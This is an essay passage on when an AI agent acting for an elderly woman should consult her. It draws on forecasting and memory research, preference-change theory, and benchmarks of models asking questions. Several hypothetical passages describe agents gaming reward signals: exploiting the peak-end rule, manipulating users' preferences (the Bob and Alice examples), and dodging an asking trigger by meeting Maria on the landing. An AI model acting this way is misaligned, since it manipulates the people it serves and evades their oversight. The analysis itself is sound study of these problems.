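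Maria's case is more like ordinary days than dialysis. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, had 209 Australian adults predict their feelings for the next day and the next week. The participants then rated how they felt up to nine times a day, and later rated those feelings from memory.

| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Forecast | Remembered | Felt at the time |
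|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings, one day | 46.6 | 44.6 | 43.4 |
| Negative feelings, one day | 29.5 | 29.5 | 23.7 |
| Positive feelings, one week | 46.7 | 48.9 | 43.4 |
| Negative feelings, one week | 39.7 | 31.6 | 23.7 |

The forecasts for one day were off by only a few points, but people expected a noticeably worse week than they had. They were also fairly good at predicting which days would be better. When someone forecast a day 10 points more positive than usual, it was about 2.6 points more positive on average. Maria's agent could therefore trust her more about which of two afternoons she would enjoy than about how much she would enjoy either.

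In a second study, each morning for two weeks, 69 people in the United States named the thing they were least looking forward to. On a scale from 1 to 5, they expected it to feel 0.16 points more negative and 0.15 points less positive than it did. The errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice as large. Moeck and colleagues also mention earlier research in which people underestimated how much they would enjoy talking to strangers. If this holds for Maria, she may turn down visits she would have liked. But the participants in both studies were, on average, much younger than she is, and most were women predicting familiar kinds of day, so the results are weaker evidence about someone who has never had a regular visitor.

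### Felt and remembered

An agent could ask how the visit went after it is over, but people's memories of an experience can differ from how it felt. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an experiment in which people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which hurt less but was still painful for most of them. When they could choose which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

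Psychologists explain this with the *peak-end rule*, which says that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last moments. *From Experience to Memory* describes early evidence from a study in which viewers rated their feelings continuously during short film clips, then rated each clip as a whole. The average of the peak and end ratings best predicted the overall rating. Colonoscopy patients judged their pain in much the same way, and how long the procedure took had little effect on their judgments.

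Suppose Maria's mood is 6 out of 10 in every quarter of an hour of one visit. During another visit it is 3, 3, 3 and then 9, because the visitor brings out a cake. The second visit averages only 4.5, but its peak and its end are both 9, so by the peak-end rule she would remember it as much the better one. An agent rewarded for how she rates visits afterwards could learn to send tiring visitors with good cakes, even if it never lied to her and she always answered sincerely.

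The rule may not apply to ordinary visits, however. *Affective integration in climate change communication* cites a meta-analysis that found a strong, stable effect, but *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes several limits. The influence of the peak and the end fades somewhere between three and seven weeks later. When people judged whole days, the time-weighted average of their feelings predicted their judgments best, and the ending hardly mattered. Asking Maria a month after the visit might therefore avoid the effect of the cake, but by then she would be relying more on her general ideas about visitors than on what happened.

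In Moeck and colleagues' data, people's forecasts and memories of their negative feelings on a single day agreed almost exactly, but both were about 6 points higher than what people had felt at the time. If Maria's expectations and memories agree, an agent could be wrong to treat that as confirmation, because both may come from her general picture of how her days go.

### Preferences that change

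Maria's answer can also be accurate when she gives it but out of date a month later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore this and order fast food. Both requests are sincere. If the assistant is rewarded for her future satisfaction, it may earn the most reward by soothing her worries about her health until she is content with fast food.

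The usual mathematical model of an agent's decisions has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead give the person a state of mind that the agent's actions can change, with a separate reward function for each state. In their main example, an agent can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. After three showings the total is +100, so an agent that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

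Having an agent plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. For example, clickbait pleases a user now but makes them trust the site less later, so only a short-sighted system has a reason to use it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement the agent should serve.

| Whose judgement counts | What could go wrong for Maria |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The agent makes her easier to please |
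| Hers at the end, looking back | Any influence is fine if she ends up approving |
| Hers today | The agent holds her to today's tastes |
| Hers as it would have developed without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on that |
| Hers at each moment, if the agent leaves her preferences to develop naturally | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Hers about the next moment only | The agent ignores delayed harm |
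| One version of her that someone has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version, so that none would prefer the agent to have done nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

All eight either allow influence that people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be of much use. Carroll and colleagues use a case from Parfit to show that judging everything by a person's present view isn't safe. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An agent that serves today's Derek would encourage him, and he would hate being a poet once he became one. Hibbard's simulation of the present Maria has the same problem. Regularly relearning her values may not be enough, because once an agent has influenced someone, their answers will reflect that influence.

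Carroll and colleagues use very small examples and assume the agent knows exactly how people's preferences change. They think this assumption strengthens their point, since the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends who change their minds without a theory of how to do it.

Some later work focuses on how the agent influences people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants fitted closely to a person's past preferences will drift away from her as she and her society change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people often work out their preferences while answering. More people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the facts are the same. People also express different preferences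 when they choose between options than when they rate or price them. On this view, asking Maria a question already influences her. "Are you lonely?" and "Would you like someone to play cards with?" may get different answers, and the first may also lead her to think of herself as lonely.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how AI systems change people's preferences over time. They want changes that people endorse on reflection, that rest on accurate beliefs, and that involve no manipulation. These conditions are sensible, and they allow for teachers and therapists, who change what people want and often do them good. But somebody still has to judge which changes meet the conditions, and Carroll and colleagues thought designers could hardly avoid that choice.

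### What a sincere answer counts for

How much these errors matter depends on what wellbeing is. A hedonist thinks Maria's wellbeing consists in how her days feel, so her answer is only evidence of it. Her report of how she feels now is very good evidence, and her forecasts and memories are weaker. In the cold-water experiment, a hedonist would go by what people felt rather than what they remembered, and would call the longer trial the worse one.

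On a simple desire theory, the visit is good for Maria because she wants it. She could want it without being asked, so her answer is still only evidence, but it is evidence of the desire that makes the visit good. If she has no settled wish until the agent asks, thinking about the question may create one, and the consultation then helps make the visit good for her. On a version that counts only informed desires, she must also still want the visit once she knows what visits are like. Both versions have trouble with Derek, who wanted to be a poet and then didn't, because neither settles whether his earlier or later desire should count.

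A list theorist would treat Maria's answer as good evidence about her enjoyment and friendships but poor evidence about her health. If autonomy is on the list, choosing is itself part of her good, so a sincere "no" has some value even when it rests on a mistaken forecast. A "yes" the agent obtained by manipulation would lack that value. On any of these theories, Maria keeps her say over who comes into her flat even if her forecast is wrong.

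### Letting answers and signs correct each other

Maria's face and her answers often mislead for different reasons, so an agent can learn more from both than from either alone. Suppose half of all visits do her good. The device shows a happy reading in 80% of the good visits and in 40% of the others, when she smiles out of politeness. When asked afterwards if she wants another visit, she says yes after 80% of the good ones and 20% of the others. The chance that a visit did her good is 67% given only a happy reading and 80% given only a yes. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance is 89% after a happy reading and a yes. After a happy reading and a no, it is 33%, and the agent has reason to suspect a polite smile.

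The gain depends on the errors being independent. Suppose that whenever she says yes after a bad visit, she was also smiling politely during it. Then the two signals together give only 76% confidence, less than her "yes" alone. An agent rewarded for both signals would make matters worse, because it would look for visits that produced smiles and requests together, whatever the reason.

The agent can also use people's answers and the signs to interpret each other. Maria can explain that she smiles when her knees hurt, or that the bulb over the table has burned out. The signs can in turn help her predict how she will feel. If she dreads every visit but usually enjoys it, the agent could tell her so before she decides about the next one. This takes her forecasting error into account without overruling her, though the agent would also have to mention the visits she didn't enjoy.

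Asking at several different times also helps. Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants on long-term outcomes and having them check in with people from time to time. An agent could ask Maria before a visit, that evening and again a month later, and compare the answers. To catch false beliefs she can't detect herself, it would need outside evidence, such as her sister's account of why the neighbour stopped calling.

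Comparing Maria's answers with her readings won't reveal a problem if the agent has changed what she wants. If its company had slowly replaced everyone else's, she might smile all day and say she wanted nothing more. Her readings and answers would agree, and only her older answers would show that she used to want to see people. An agent that kept those answers could show them to her and ask what had changed, but an agent rewarded for her present contentment would have no reason to.

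## Could a fixed rule about asking replace judgement in each case?

Even if the agent compares Maria's answers with her readings, it must still decide when to ask her, and it will decide badly if it has a poor idea of her welfare. The agent that wrongly put its confidence at 99% saw no point in asking her about the visitor. A standing rule, which sets out in advance when the agent must ask, would have made it ask anyway. The agent's makers, the volunteer service or Maria herself could write such a rule.

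### Always, never, or on a trigger

Suppose the agent makes 100 decisions for Maria in a month. Ninety-five are small, such as which soup to order. In each of these, a good choice gains 1 point, a bad one loses 2, and the agent chooses well 95% of the time. The other five are like the original visitor case, with a 70% chance of +10 and a 30% chance of −20. Each question takes away 1 point, and Maria answers correctly if she thinks about it.

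| Rule | Questions | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask, and Maria thinks about each question | 100 | 25 |
| Always ask, and Maria says yes to everything | 100 | −14 |
| Never ask | 0 | 86 |
| Ask on a trigger that picks out exactly the five big decisions | 5 | 111 |
| Ask on a trigger that misses two big decisions and catches ten small ones | 13 | 92 |

Always asking protects Maria from an overconfident agent, and anyone can check a log to see whether the agent followed the rule. But the questions about soup cancel most of the benefit. If she starts approving everything, as Feng and colleagues feared users would, the net benefit becomes negative. The rule would also need an exception for emergencies.

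An agent that asks more often may still ask about the wrong thing. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, studied small language models that made bookings for simulated customers. The researchers replaced up to 40% of the sentences in the customers' replies with a marker for inaudible speech. Warning the models that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a gap, yet their success rate changed by less than 2 points. The models also listed as missing about half of the details they had already received. When the researchers returned to 150 conversations at the point where a detail seemed to have been lost, one well-placed request recovered far more than asking after every gap.

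A rule of never asking does well in the table because most decisions are small. But it allows an average of one or two harmful visits each month, and the table's total does not account for permission.

A trigger rule is meant to keep the five useful questions and drop the rest. One common version has the agent ask before any action it can't undo. It would ask before throwing out Maria's old letters but not before ordering soup. A visit is harder to classify, because she can cancel it beforehand but can't get the afternoon back. The rule also applies to each action separately. Each of twenty visits is easy to cancel, but together they might crowd out time with her sister and harm that relationship in a way that takes years to repair.

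Another rule would require the agent to ask whenever a mistake would do serious harm. The agent has to estimate the harm before it can apply this rule, and if it doesn't know about a weakened immune system, it will class the visit as minor.

An agent could also ask whenever an action goes beyond what the person requested. This rule is easier to check, since the agent only has to compare the action with what Maria said. The agent would ask about the visitor, whom she never requested, but also about things nobody would mind, such as adding her sister's birthday to the calendar. The rule is also hard to apply when the request is vague. If Maria said "I'd like a bit more going on this week", she might or might not have had a visitor in mind.

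### Where the judgement goes

With any of these rules, someone still has to judge what is good for Maria, or at least what she would want a say in. The person who writes the rule makes part of that judgement in advance, and the agent makes the rest when it decides whether the rule covers a particular case.

A fixed rule moves the judgement from the agent to the rule's writer, which can improve it. The writer has time to think, can consult many older people, and can be accountable to them for the result. Someone writing a rule in advance also gains nothing from Maria's good mood when the rule is applied, whereas an agent rewarded for her mood does. If Maria writes the rule, the decision stays with her. But the writer doesn't know the details of each case, such as which volunteer is free that day.

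How much the agent still has to judge depends on the rule's wording. Under "Ask before doing anything that could seriously affect her wellbeing", the agent must still judge each case, because it has to estimate her wellbeing to know whether the rule applies. "Ask before booking anyone she hasn't met to come into the flat" requires little more than checking a name against a list, so it would work even for an agent that had confused happiness with smiling. But this narrower rule is crude. It would delay a locksmith when she is locked in, it doesn't cover a stranger who rings her every evening, and it would let the agent book her sister's ex-husband without asking, because she has met him.

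The rule's writer can add exceptions, but then the agent needs judgement again to recognise emergencies, nuisance callers and family quarrels. I think this is the central issue in choosing between rules and judgement. A rule can replace an agent's judgement about welfare only where its trigger is something the agent can observe without using that judgement, and few of the things that matter to Maria correspond closely to what it can observe.

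A trigger is also a measure, so Goodhart's law applies to it. An agent that loses points for each question it asks has a reason to find plans that narrowly avoid the trigger, such as having the volunteers meet Maria on the landing.

### Ten models and a keyword rule

DelegationBench, which Pochampally published in October 2026, gives some idea of how well language models make these judgements. Each of its 156 scenarios contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Pochampally gave ten models from five families every scenario five times, for 7,800 decisions in all.

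The test centers on 48 pairs of scenarios. The two scenarios in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, what is at stake, whether it can be undone, or whether other people will see it. In one pair, the agent is about to move a meeting. The user has said "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" in one scenario, but in the other has only asked the agent to review the calendar for conflicts and report back. A similar pair for Maria would contrast "Book the volunteer for Tuesday" with "Find out what the volunteer service offers."

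Pochampally compared the models with the majority view of the three students who had labelled the scenarios. He also wrote a three-line rule, under which an agent asks for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest missing information, asks permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule matched the majority view 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, whose scores ranged from 50.6% to 73.4%. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, whereas the models shifted in the expected direction in 46–71% of them. In the calendar pair, for example, only the instruction differs, and the rule doesn't check the instruction for risky words.

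He wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show that a bad policy can get a good score, so its score of 69.1% doesn't mean that keyword rules work in general. The students' judgements are also an imprecise standard, since they agreed only moderately and were unanimous on just 79 scenarios. Each student matched the other two 74–80% of the time, so the best models were about as close to the students as the students were to each other.

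The models and the students disagreed most about going beyond a request. When the user no longer asked for the action, every model's likelihood of taking it fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and in 8 of the 12 cases a majority would still have acted. So the models treated the limits of the request almost as a standing rule, while the students thought a helpful agent may sometimes go further. The students' view may be reasonable for moving a meeting, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent should send someone to an old woman's door.

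Other features had less consistent effects. Making the action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that agreed with the students most often, didn't change its rate of acting in any of the 12 pairs about stakes. These figures are rough, since 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

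### Judging and doing

In the main test, the models only commented on a proposed action. Pochampally then gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question. Every model asked less often in the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash dropped from 40.0% to 6.7%.

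The cause isn't clear, because the tasks differed from the judgements in several ways. In the tasks, the models had to come up with their own action instead of judging a proposed one, and nothing reminded them that they could ask for permission. Still, if someone described the visitor to Maria's agent and asked what it would do, the answer could badly mislead them about whether it would consult her. The wording of the question also matters. Across five equivalent ways of presenting the same choice, one model's rate of acting varied by 52.5 points, though another's varied by only 4.2.

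Written rules removed most of these problems. Pochampally gave three of the models cases where the right decision followed from an explicit policy, and they scored 97.3–100% on a measure that gives equal weight to cases where the model should act and cases where it should ask. With ordinary written policies, they made six mistakes, all of them unnecessary questions. They also made every decision correctly at 17 points in a set of shop tasks with working tools, so their good results weren't limited to commenting on someone else's plan.

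This is the best evidence for standing rules, and it fits the argument about wording. The models applied a policy almost perfectly when the facts in front of them settled how it applied. But somebody had already done the difficult part by writing a policy that the facts could settle. The test can't show how the models would apply a rule about "serious" effects on Maria, when two careful people might disagree about whether it applies.

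A rule also has to cover what happens after the question. When Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to questions that asked only for permission, the models acted in 97.5% of cases. After questions about timing, the same reply led to action only a third of the time, because it didn't specify when to act. If the agent asks Maria, "Shall I book someone, or would you rather go out?", it can follow a rule that requires asking and still learn nothing if she answers yes.

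### Noticing that something is missing

An agent can only ask about a gap it has noticed. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with several pieces of essential information missing, ambiguous or contradictory, 1,131 in all. The agents could ask a simulated colleague who knew the answers.

| Model and type of task | Success with all the facts | Success when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about |
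|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |

Success means at least one correct result in three tries. The fall looks large partly because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. Developers have since released stronger models, so the more lasting lesson is that agents may notice more gaps when they can explore. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request.

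Gulati and colleagues found that settling the goal early saves the most work, but a rule of asking everything at the start would miss many questions that arise only once the work begins. Maria's agent might learn only from the booking form that the service wants a spare key left with a neighbour, and Maria may have strong views about that.

Trinh and colleagues scored an agent's questions on the share that were relevant and the share of gaps they covered, combined so that a low score on either pulls down the total. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four out of five gaps scores only 14.5%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a version of this score improved both its questions and its results. Practice on databases helped it with programming and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of triggers.

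### Questions that lose their value

The value of a question also depends on which agent asks it. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define this value as the difference between how well an agent does if it asks and how well the same agent does if it carries on but can still ask something later. They measured it by running both options several times from the same point in a conversation with a simulated user.

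Suppose an agent plans a good week for Maria 60% of the time without asking her anything, and 80% of the time if it first asks whether she likes mornings. Asking raises its success rate by 20 percentage points. After more training, the agent succeeds 80% of the time without asking and 85% with her answer, so asking adds only 5 points. Training could also increase the benefit of asking, if the agent used to ignore her answers and learns to use them. Either way, a rule with a fixed threshold for asking would be out of date.

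Huang and colleagues therefore trained the agent together with the part of the system that predicts a question's value. With a small model, their method had the highest average score in all ten settings they tried, and beat the best alternative by 13.2 points on travel planning. Updating the predictor gave better average results than freezing it in all six comparisons.

Some of the rival methods ask whenever an estimate passes a threshold. One of them, CLAM, raised the untrained model's score on travel planning from 27% to 46%, but lowered it from 49% to 20% on another task in the same collection. A simple rule about asking can help in one setting and do harm in another, and its writer may not know which until someone measures it. The method these rivals were compared with has its own limitation, because a researcher can restart a simulated traveller as often as necessary but can't rerun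 a real day like Maria's Tuesday.

### A rule with a guarantee

When a mistake would be irreparable, a designer might want proof that the agent asks often enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, looked for conditions under which such a proof exists. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent tries to maximise the chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances at each step. A good average isn't enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe on each of 1,000 decisions gets through all of them only about 37% of the time.

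Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many compartments, where advice about one is no help in the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most compartments, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

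The positive result needs two main assumptions. The first is that an action the mentor approved in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the possible loss growing at most in proportion to the difference between the two situations. The second is that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent acts on what it has learned, but asks the mentor at random with a small probability, and also whenever the situation is too unlike every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. Over time, both the share of decisions it asks about and its total extra risk compared with the mentor shrink towards zero.

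An agent can follow the standing rule "ask when the case is unfamiliar" without judging welfare, because the rule requires only a measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues don't require the agent to know how likely a catastrophe is, either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, extends the approach to agents whose actions can permanently change the situations they face later.

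Maria's case makes each assumption doubtful. An agent that records only a volunteer's age, references and free afternoons can't distinguish her sister's ex-husband from the last three visitors she enjoyed. The mentor's policy is assumed to stay the same, but Maria's tastes change. The guarantee is only that the agent will do almost as well as the mentor, so if Maria tends to turn down visits she would have liked, the agent will learn to do the same.

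The guarantee is also slow to take effect. If one number describes each situation, the proven limit on the share of decisions on which the agent must ask halves only when the agent has made about 64 times as many decisions. With ten numbers, it takes about four trillion times as many. These are worst-case limits that leave out some smaller terms. An agent might do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will within Maria's lifetime.

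An agent that follows this rule is also meant to ask less and less often, so the rule can't cover decisions that need Maria's permission each time.

### From files and code to a life

Most of these experiments concern files, meetings, orders, databases and code. The finding that models ask less when they act than when they judge seems most likely to carry over, because it concerns how models behave when they have a task to finish, and booking a visitor is also a task. The success with explicit rules should carry over to rules about Maria that refer to facts in the agent's records, such as who has visited before or what she has already approved.

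The scores are less informative about wellbeing. Trinh and colleagues accepted a gap only if it had one unambiguous answer, which rules out nearly everything an agent might want to know about how Maria should spend her week. In DelegationBench, a file in the bin can be restored for 30 days, and to its owner the restored file is the same as the original. Maria can cancel all further visits after a bad one, but she will still remember it. The simulated users also answered every question they were asked, so researchers can use these tests to count questions but not to find out when a real person stops listening.

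A wrong database query usually gives a wrong result that somebody can check, so an agent can learn from it, but an agent that misjudges someone's wellbeing may see only polite smiles. Judgement has less chance to improve with experience when mistakes are hard to see afterwards, which is a reason to settle some questions in advance with a rule.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies' guidelines for how their models should behave mostly leave when to ask to judgement. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI adds that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. A visitor at the door is a real-world side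 effect, but neither passage specifies whether controlling it means asking first.

Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules. *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026 for its Claude models (announced in *Claude's new constitution*, 2026), grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. But the company argues that rules fail to anticipate every situation, and it worries about what a model learns from following a rule blindly. For example, a model that always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might come to care more about covering itself than about the person.

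Anthropic wants Claude to seek clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity" but to avoid checking in more than necessary on simple tasks. It also wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. Its absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, cover things like weapons capable of mass killing, and none concerns an unwanted visitor.

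Anthropic also thinks rules work better in some cases, such as when errors would be severe or there is reason to doubt the model's judgement. The experiments with smiles, thumbs-up ratings and misled users give reason to doubt a model's judgement about wellbeing. So someone could accept Anthropic's general preference for judgement and still want a firm rule about who comes into Maria's flat.

Another of its suggestions, which falls between a rule and a single decision, is that Claude can imagine the same message coming from 1,000 different people and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Applied to 1,000 residents with falling mood readings, this would probably lead an agent to ask, because some would be distressed by a stranger and it can't tell which. But the agent would be making the rule itself, on the spot, from its own guesses about the residents.

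Microsoft relies more on fixed limits. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which it plans to revise and then use in training, according to Reuters's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. The models must never resist correction or shutdown. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that they also may not extend a task beyond what someone has authorised, a limit close to the trigger about going outside the request. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) adds that businesses and users can adjust the models' behaviour but can't override the requirements about human control.

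For harmful requests, by contrast, the draft has the models weigh how likely and severe the harm is and whether it can be undone, so Microsoft too combines fixed rules with judgement. The draft also acknowledges that models may depart from the written code in new or ambiguous situations.

One of the tests Microsoft has designed to go with the code resembles Maria's case. It checks whether a model declines to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). A model that passed would let Maria decide whether to move into sheltered housing. Whether accepting a weekly visitor is also a high-stakes decision depends on how much it would matter to her, and Microsoft says it is still an open question how to measure human wellbeing.
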